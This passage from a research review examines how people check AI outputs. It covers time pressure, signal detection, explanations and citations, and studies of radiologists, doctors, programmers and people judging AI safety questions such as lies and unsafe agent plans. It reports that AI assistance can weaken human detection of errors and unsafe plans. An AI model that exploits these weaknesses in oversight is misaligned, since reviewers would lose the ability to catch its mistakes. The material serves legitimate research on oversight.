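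This shows little about continuous distraction. The half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen after the interruption, so a student could see where to resume. An analyst who takes a phone call while adding figures in their head has nothing to show them where they stopped.

Deadlines put more lasting pressure on the reviewer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

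Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first said 20%, saw 40% from the AI and then said 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, so the deadline made people rely on the AI slightly more.

Time pressure did not make the professionals abandon right answers more often. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test. The professionals switched from a right answer to a wrong one, in line with a wrong AI estimate, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without, or about 7% each. When they switched, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this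 difference might be due to chance.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. The denominator of the 7% also includes images on which the AI was right, so the figure isn't an overreliance rate. Overall the AI helped. With the countdown, estimates were off by about 15 percentage points when people worked alone and 12 when they had the AI's advice.

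In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

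The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. Accuracy on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. They also followed correct advice less often, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. This may be partly because some people read the chatbot's answer but ran out of time to enter it. If so, running out of time could also have hidden an increase in their willingness to follow wrong advice.

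Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people depended on automation more under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly lowered accuracy, and people used AI advice less appropriately. Taking more time evidently doesn't guarantee a better check, since participants in the same study who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, yet also used it less well overall.

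*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) hypothesizes that time limits increase overreliance when people see the AI's answer first, but not necessarily when they must answer first themselves. If that is right, a deadline is more likely to increase overreliance among reviewers who start from a finished draft.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Even a rested reviewer with no deadline who examines every output will probably accept more errors as they become harder to recognise. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions based on unclear evidence, gives a way to calculate how many.

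Suppose a reviewer examines each output and forms a suspicion score for it. Scores for right outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for wrong outputs follow a curve of the same shape with a higher average, *d*, which is the reviewer's sensitivity. When *d* is 0, the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, and when it is 3 or more, the curves barely overlap.

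The reviewer rejects any output whose score is above a decision threshold, *t*. To set it, they have to consider how common errors are as well as how suspicious the output looks. A score of *x* is e^(*dx* − *d*²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If a share *q* of outputs is wrong, and accepting a wrong output costs the same as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should reject when *q* times this factor is greater than 1 − *q*. The best threshold is therefore

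*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) / *d*

If one output in ten is wrong, the threshold is 2.1 for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and 2.7 for one with a sensitivity of 1. The table shows the best that each can do with 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Sensitivity | Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Outputs accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 12 | 91% | 34 |
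| 2 | 46 | 16 | 94% | 70 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 99% | 99 |

Suppose nine in ten AI outputs are right, and the reviewer knows this. If sensitivity, the reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, falls from 2 to 1, even the best possible reviewer goes from catching 46% of errors to catching 4.5%. Acceptance rises from 94% to 99%, although the reviewer trusts the AI no more than before and saves no effort by accepting. This happens because when the evidence is weak, an output has to look very suspicious to outweigh the high chance that it is right. At a sensitivity of 1, reviewing is nearly pointless because the reviewer makes 99 mistakes per 1,000 outputs, compared with 100 from accepting everything.

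Complex checks can lower sensitivity because uncertainties accumulate. Suppose the loan conclusion depended on one amount that the analyst could only estimate, and the analyst's sensitivity to a mistake of a given size was 2. If the conclusion instead depended on the sum of four such amounts, each with the same independent uncertainty, the total would be twice as uncertain, because the uncertainty of the sum grows with the square root of the number of amounts. The analyst's sensitivity to the same mistake would fall to 1.

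Lower sensitivity makes a reviewer accept more outputs only when accepting would be the better choice without any evidence. If missing an error is 90 times as bad as rejecting a right output, the ideal reviewer rejects 56% of right outputs at a sensitivity of 2 and 96% at a sensitivity of 1. An analyst who would lose their job over a false loan conclusion might therefore cut nearly all loan conclusions that are hard to check.

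In the example with equal costs, the best threshold rises from 2.1 to 2.7 when sensitivity falls from 2 to 1, because a reviewer with weaker evidence needs a more extreme score before rejecting an output. A researcher who measures a higher threshold for hard outputs can therefore call this a bias only if the threshold is higher than the best one for that sensitivity, error rate and balance of costs.

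In the prescribing experiment, students' sensitivity without alerts was about 1.9 on short lists and 1.2 on long ones, if the safe medicines they withheld are counted as false alarms. The estimate is crude, since a forgotten medicine looks the same as a rejected one, but it suggests that the long lists may have been harder to check even though students missed no more of the dangerous medicines.

### How well experts spot planted errors

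*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people recognise an AI's errors after examining the evidence themselves. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants to verify the scores rather than copy them, but didn't tell them that some errors were planted.

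The analysis includes 26 planted errors. Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as disagreement, the experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.1. They disagreed with 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, as expected if larger errors are easier to see.

At this sensitivity, experts suspicious enough to catch 80% of the planted errors would also have rejected about 39% of the correct scores. If only one score in ten had been wrong, and accepting a wrong score was as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best policy would have been to catch about 8% of the errors and accept the rest.

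The 44% depends on the researchers' cutoff, which counted a 3 out of 5 as a miss. Teaching quality is also partly a matter of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so some of the misses may have been disagreements about what score a video deserved. On the other hand, Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that the experts couldn't have verified from the video, which made the test easier than much real reviewing.

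Gaps in knowledge limited the experts too. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, whereas the AI detected the mistake. One expert said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

The planted errors did little damage to the final scores. The experts changed their own score in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, and 17% of those changes moved towards the false score. They had made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so they could miss its error and still keep a sound score. An analyst who receives a finished brief has no earlier answer to keep, and any error they miss reaches the purchasing manager.

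## Explanations and sources attached to an answer

A finished brief often comes with material meant to support it, such as the AI's explanation of how it reached the loan conclusion, or quotes from the documents it used or links to them. This material makes the conclusion easier to check if it quickly leads the analyst to evidence that could prove the conclusion wrong. But sometimes it only makes the conclusion look well founded, and the analyst may then accept the material as a substitute for checking.

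### What an explanation has to do

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper judges success by complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. It uses this demanding standard because people tend to agree more with an AI that explains itself. If the AI is more accurate than the person, agreeing more will improve the person's results even if the person has stopped thinking.

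Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. A computer can take an extremely long time to work out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. But anyone who has a finished colouring can check it by looking at each border once. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze makes the solution easy to check.

A certificate may settle only part of the question. A path that crosses a maze wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but not that the exit is out of reach. A valid path to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, although people would still have to trust that no shorter paths existed. For the loan conclusion, quotations from the five documents can show that the AI copied the amounts correctly, but not that the supplier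 has no other debts falling due.

The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify an answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI instead judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible, and the reader can find that out only by reading the rest. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, and the reader may then wrongly reject the answer or have to redo the whole task.

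Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, this matters less than whether the explanation helps someone verify the answer. For example, if an analyst needs to know whether a supplier can repay a loan, a quotation from the loan agreement helps even if the AI found its answer some other way.

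As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known. The sorting also required judgement, since they classed an AI's written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in one study but its interactive arguments in a similar task as verifiable in another. A stronger test would have people rate how verifiable the explanations are before anyone runs the experiments. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance that draws on the paper, warns that measures against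 overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

### Paths and highlighted words

In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people could not verify the AI's answers from the explanations alone. One group of 103 people saw only the profession the AI had chosen. The other 97 also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that choice.

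Highlights gave an advantage on easy biographies, but it shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous. In the statistical model, it disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where about 60% of people without AI choose the same profession. Beyond that point, the highlights may have made people slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer. The evidence is moderate, since a pattern this strong would appear about 4% of the time if difficulty made no difference to the effect of the highlights. A similar pattern in people's accuracy could easily be chance.

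In the maze studies, by contrast, highlighted paths clearly helped only in the hardest mazes. The two results are compatible because the explanations require different knowledge. Anyone can trace a highlighted path, and the highlight saves more work in larger mazes, which take much longer to solve but only a little longer to trace a path through.

A highlighted word can alert people to an AI's mistake only if they already know the answer. If the AI chooses "surgeon" and highlights "hospital", only readers who are fairly sure that the person is a physician can see that the AI gave "hospital" too much weight.

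The easy tasks also differed in how much highlighting could help. There were almost no errors for a highlighted path to prevent on easy mazes, but the AI misled some people on even the easiest biographies.

This account came after the results. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, since people could judge those themselves. Neither experiment varied both the work and the knowledge needed for a check. An experiment by Wang and Yin, as described by Zhang and colleagues, gives the account some separate support. Explanations of how much each factor had contributed to an AI's answer improved people's reliance on it in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about.

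For the same reason, an explanation may be least useful to the reviewers who most need it, such as an analyst who can't tell operating cash flow from free cash flow.

### Full documents, passages and AI explanations

A reviewer often has to choose between reading a source and reading a shorter substitute. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared these options with 162 members of the public. Each person reviewed 15 AI-generated answers about details in three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, containing plausible errors that the researchers had asked an AI to write, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada.

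A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by an AI. Neither of these groups could open the full article. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the groups' average acceptance and accuracy.

| Material | Time per judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
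|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The times cover only the judgements that participants got right. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and these differences could be due to chance. People who saw explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share in either of the other groups. Their overall accuracy was still similar because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those, so a manager who looked only at speed and accuracy might choose the explanations. They were as confident as the other groups, and trusted the AI that produced the answers more than those groups did.

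These participants had only the explanation to check the answer against, so they weren't necessarily careless. The researchers had told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had actually instructed that AI to justify every answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, so anyone who simply followed the explanations would have caught those errors and missed the rest. The 40% may therefore reflect the explanations as much as the people reading them.

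Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether people rely too much on AI. The usual one, grading by outcome, counts every accepted error against the person. They prefer grading by strategy, which treats accepting an answer as appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, many of these acceptances were reasonable, given what the participants had heard. The fault lay in the design, which replaced the evidence with a second AI's opinion.

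Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers (the location of the study and the technology it used) with synthesized ones (the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions). This analysis was exploratory, so its results need confirming. For simple answers, the type of material made no clear difference to accuracy. For synthesized answers, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article and accepted far more of what they saw. People seemed more inclined to rely on the explanation instead of checking when the answer was harder to check.

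People who saw passages from an article accepted fewer synthesized answers than people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues speculate that participants preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. For example, three paragraphs might mention only two of the three threats listed in an answer.

The overall results fit this suggestion. By a rough calculation, sensitivity was about 2.0 with the article and 1.9 with the passages, so both groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The people with passages caught more errors and rejected more right answers mainly because they had a lower threshold for rejecting an answer.

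Rejecting an answer was also easy in this study. It took one click and, unlike in the maze studies, participants didn't have to supply another answer.

### How often people open the sources

Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's response to an article if the participant had hardly opened the supporting material. Their results therefore describe people who looked at that material, which many people don't do.

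*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its search results, people clicked one of the summary's sources in only about 1% of visits. Most of them probably had no reason to doubt the summary, and for many everyday questions an error would do little harm, so the figure is a poor guide to what a professional reviewer would do.

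People asked to judge accuracy open more sources, but still not many. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were highly satisfied with most of the systems, including one whose references were often inaccurate. The exact percentages mean little with so few students, and some may have already known the answers.

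In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. This figure overstates the checking, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

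How often people open the sources attached to an answer depends heavily on the setting. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. In the team's later online experiment, with 308 people and nobody watching, the rate was 26%. Of these people, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. An organisation that observes its reviewers during a trial may therefore overestimate how much they will check afterwards.

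### Sources that nobody opens

A source can influence people who never open it. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Relevant citations raised the rating by about 0.4 points, while citations taken at random from other people's questions raised it by only about 0.1. But people who checked a random citation trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before.

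*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults read AI-generated answers to questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references increased trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid, broken or invented. Invented references may look more plausible than random ones, which could explain why the two experiments disagree. References clearly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some checking as well as trust.

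Someone can rate an answer highly and still reject it, so higher trust doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. Kim and colleagues measured acceptance directly. They gave people two-choice questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three real and relevant sources, both, or neither.

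| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Many people would have got these questions wrong without an AI, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute values. Explanations increased agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, perhaps partly because people who had an explanation seemed slightly less inclined to click on the sources.

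Sources alone may not be the best choice for every AI. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the share of correct decisions by about 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, adding the explanation would produce more correct decisions overall once the AI was right more than 57% of the time. An organisation that cares mainly about catching the AI's errors might still prefer to leave the explanation out.

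People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when it was consistent. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers, although checking the contradiction took at most one division.

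When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a relevant source still gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. They gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. People who clicked spent about two minutes on each question, twice as long as those who didn't, but a reader who opens a general page about Brazil still has to find the right numbers and compare them.

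Some errors can't be found by following the links. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays the evidence behind an AI's answers about food and disease. The paper points out that an answer can misrepresent the evidence, that the AI can retrieve the wrong evidence, and that the evidence itself can be incomplete or false. The six food scientists who tried the tool could trace some of these faults, but they couldn't verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Likewise, if the AI never retrieved the clause that lets the lender demand early repayment, every link in the supplier brief could lead to a genuine passage that supports the text, and the analyst would discover the clause only by reading the loan agreement.

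## Evidence from medicine, law, software and AI safety review

A radiologist checks an AI's reading of a scan by looking at the scan again. A programmer reads and runs the code, and a lawyer looks up the cases. Researchers have measured how often people in such jobs accept an AI's mistakes, but they have rarely varied how hard the checking is while keeping everything else the same. Their results are therefore better evidence that professionals rely too much on AI than that harder checking makes the problem worse.

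### Radiologists and pathologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

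| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

To check a suggestion, a radiologist had to rate the image independently, which took about as much work as rating it without a suggestion. This work was the same for all radiologists, but experience makes a wrong category easier to recognise. The difference between the groups therefore fits the view that people defer more when they are less able to judge. It could also mean that senior radiologists are more willing to disagree with a machine. The study included only five senior radiologists.

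The table has no ratings made without a suggestion, so it does not show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Some of the twelve images may have been hard to rate anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists also got faster during the session. They may have been checking less, or just getting used to the software.

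In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) and once without. In half of the scans, the software marked something harmless.

Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that these harmless spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 ratings. When the software marked the spots, they were certain in only 7. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the three very experienced ones stayed at 19.

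The mark showed readers where to look, so finding the evidence took almost no effort. They still needed knowledge to tell an aneurysm from a normal loop or branch in a vessel. This resembles the experiment with ambiguous biographies, where people deferred even though there was little to read.

The software also cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. The very experienced radiologists saved nearly a quarter of their time without becoming more likely to believe a false alarm, so faster review isn't necessarily worse. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it.

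Some participants in this study may have accepted the AI's output without believing it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, which would look like overreliance to an observer.

A missing mark, which leaves the reader to search the whole image, can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The students in the prescribing experiment were in a similar position when no alert appeared for the dangerous medicine. Like the older mammogram study with unmarked cancers, the eye-tracking study used a set with unusually many errors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening.

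*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020) comes closer to testing difficulty itself. Pathologists classified liver cancers from tissue samples. On hard cases, they were right 76% of the time without help and 31% of the time when the AI's answer was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 91.7% and 65.4%. Accuracy with a wrong AI answer was therefore 45 percentage points lower on hard cases and 26 points lower on easier ones.

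This is weaker evidence that difficulty increases reliance than it seems, because the pathologists were already less accurate on the hard cases. Without help, they gave about 3.2 right answers for every wrong one on hard cases and 11 on easier cases. With wrong advice, the ratios were 0.45 and 1.9. Their odds of being right were therefore seven times lower with wrong advice on hard cases and six times lower on easier ones. The pathologists may have given the AI's opinion similar weight on both, and it may have decided more of the hard cases because they were less sure of those to begin with.

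The unaided figures also cover all the cases, including those the AI got right. The cases that misled the AI may have been harder for people too, which would exaggerate both drops. The effort of checking hardly varied, since a pathologist looks at the same kind of sample either way.

### Diagnoses and clinical notes

A chatbot's diagnosis takes more work to check than a mark on a scan. The doctor has to go through the patient's history and test results, consider what else could explain them, and perhaps consult a reference.

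*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

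Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the reasoning. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

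These averages understate the effect on the altered cases, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered ones. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

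The wrong recommendations may not have caused the whole gap between the groups. A doctor who recognised and ignored one would still have lacked the help that the other group received, and no group worked without the chatbot to provide a baseline. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that it did not fully protect them from being misled, but not whether it helped. Every case required a full diagnosis, and the researchers did not vary how easy the recommendations were to check.

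Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check an AI output could explain a wider pattern in medicine. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The AI directed the people reading the scans to a region they could inspect quickly. In a trial of 50 doctors working on complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so the doctors may not have been able to tell when the model was right.

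Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, and the two trials differ in almost every other way. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors also relied on the model too little, since they would have scored higher by copying it. In the Pakistan trial, doctors relied on AI too much. Poor sensitivity could produce both problems, because a doctor who can't tell good advice from bad will sometimes reject good advice and sometimes accept bad advice.

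In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists wrongly rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than they wrongly accepted it. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its diagnosis in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They had already made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so accepting its answer saved them no work.

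In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. At least some participants seem to have had doubts and accepted anyway. The paper lists difficulty of verification, plausibility and saved effort as possible reasons, but the experiment could not separate them.

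Doctors may treat an AI's advice much as they treat a person's. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to dismiss wrong diagnostic advice, whether experimenters attributed it to an AI or to a person. Those with less expertise in the task were more likely to agree with it.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. In one set of notes produced by speech recognition, reviewing the notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions are still harder to catch than false statements.

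Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) said they verified 70% of AI-drafted text on average, although most had seen the software make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted it more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more, as one would expect if people base their checking on the errors they find. The survey relied on clinicians' own accounts of their checking, and it couldn't show whether the unchecked 30% reflected carelessness or a sensible decision to skim passages where mistakes are rare.

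### People who judge AI behaviour

AI developers rely on people to judge whether a model lied, whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, or which of two replies is better. Checking can mean reading a long record of an agent's actions and comparing each one with the agent's instructions. Developers also train models on these judgements, so if a reviewer accepts an error, the next model can learn to repeat it.

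Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 such questions, including some on general facts and reasoning. The participants were members of the public with experience of online AI tasks, and each received $15 for a session of about an hour. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

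Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that people could not just pick the answer it rated highest. Another group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

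| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% alone, 20.6% assisted | +7.3 points | 62.5% alone, 61.7% assisted |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% alone, 21.8% assisted | +11.5 points | 62.5% alone, 64.5% assisted |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because the models were right on almost two-thirds of the questions and small gains there offset large losses on the rest. But an organisation that already has the AI's answer wants people to correct it when it is wrong. Of every 100 questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups answered about 37 correctly and assisted groups about 21.

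On questions about whether a model had lied, Sonnet's top-ranked answer was sometimes wrong while one of the other two candidates was right. In those cases, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Nobody could see the ranking, so they were not simply deferring to the AI's favourite. The wrong answer must have been more persuasive in itself, perhaps because whatever misled the model also misled the people.

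The second kind of assistance was supposed to assign the uncertain parts to people, but it left them with little to do except review. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

The effects varied greatly between tasks. On questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, such as in medicine or law, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On hard factual questions, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The researchers did not record internet use, but people working alone may have searched the web for those facts, while Sonnet produced its candidates without a search. If so, some people who saw the candidates probably chose one instead of looking up the answer.

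Groups working without help recognised 89.7% of an AI agent's unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when given candidate answers and 84.9% when given smaller questions. The share they missed therefore rose from about 10% to 19% and 15% respectively. With help, groups also became better at recognising safe plans, so their overall accuracy could have improved even though they missed more unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The groups may have differed in skill or effort. Each kind of assistance also came from a different model, so the comparisons cannot show which kind was worse.

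Another limit of the comparison is that the researchers defined "wrong" by the answer each model gave in a separate test, and the assistance participants saw did not always contain that answer. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore suggests that people accepted a larger share of wrong AI answers, but doesn't measure that share directly.

The study also did not separately vary the effort needed to check an output. Judging an agent's plan differs from judging a cultural fact in length, subject and required knowledge, so comparing tasks can't isolate the effect of that effort. Large increases in completion time often brought no gain in accuracy.

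Groups working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so choosing the right source every time would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78%. But when Shi and colleagues used stated confidence and similar signals to predict whether to use the person's answer or the model's, the results were on average no better than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

### Programmers and code changes

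Reviewing a code change is more like checking the loan conclusion than looking up a revenue figure. The reviewer reads the changed lines, runs tests and works out how they affect the rest of the program. A change that touches many files can interact with other code in many ways, so the review work may grow faster than the number of changed lines.

Programmers who will have to maintain the code often check the AI's output. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote. Tasks took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

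The developers made these checks even though they took a lot of work. They would bear much of the burden of a later failure, and they could reject a suggestion and write the code themselves. In the economic account, both conditions make people more likely to check. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show what share of wrong suggestions the developers accepted.

Reviewers in open-source projects have no obligation to accept anything. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines about 33,000 code changes that AI agents proposed to public projects. The changes that maintainers did not adopt tended to be larger and to affect more files. Many had failed automated tests, and some had received no meaningful attention from a reviewer.

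Here, people accepted the harder-to-check changes less often. Volunteers lose nothing by ignoring a proposal, whereas participants in the maze studies had to choose an exit. But larger changes also have more room for mistakes, so maintainers may have rejected them because they were worse, not because they were harder to check. Changes that nobody adopts also provide no evidence about the errors in those that people do adopt. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of quality, a researcher would have to present the same faulty change in two forms, one easy to check and one hard.

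### Lawyers and invented cases

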